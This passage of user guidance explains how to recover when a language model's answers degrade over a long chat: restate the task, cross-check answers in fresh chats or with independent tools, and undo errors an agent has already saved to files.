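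A user who needs to stay in the old chat should restate the whole task instead of adding another hint. Restating it recovered roughly half of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Telling a model in advance to wait until it has all the details is less reliable. Chen and colleagues tried four such methods on small models, and they helped only slightly or made things worse.

A user who doesn't know whether an answer is wrong can learn more by asking the same question in two or three new chats than by asking "are you sure?" in the old one. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Even if they agree, the model may be making the same mistake each time, so an important figure needs a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as a calculator or a test.

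A new chat doesn't fix mistakes already saved outside the conversation. An agent may have entered the wrong total in a spreadsheet or built three more files on a faulty one, and a model that opens those files in the new chat will read the error again. The user should first undo the changes or tell the model exactly which files are wrong.
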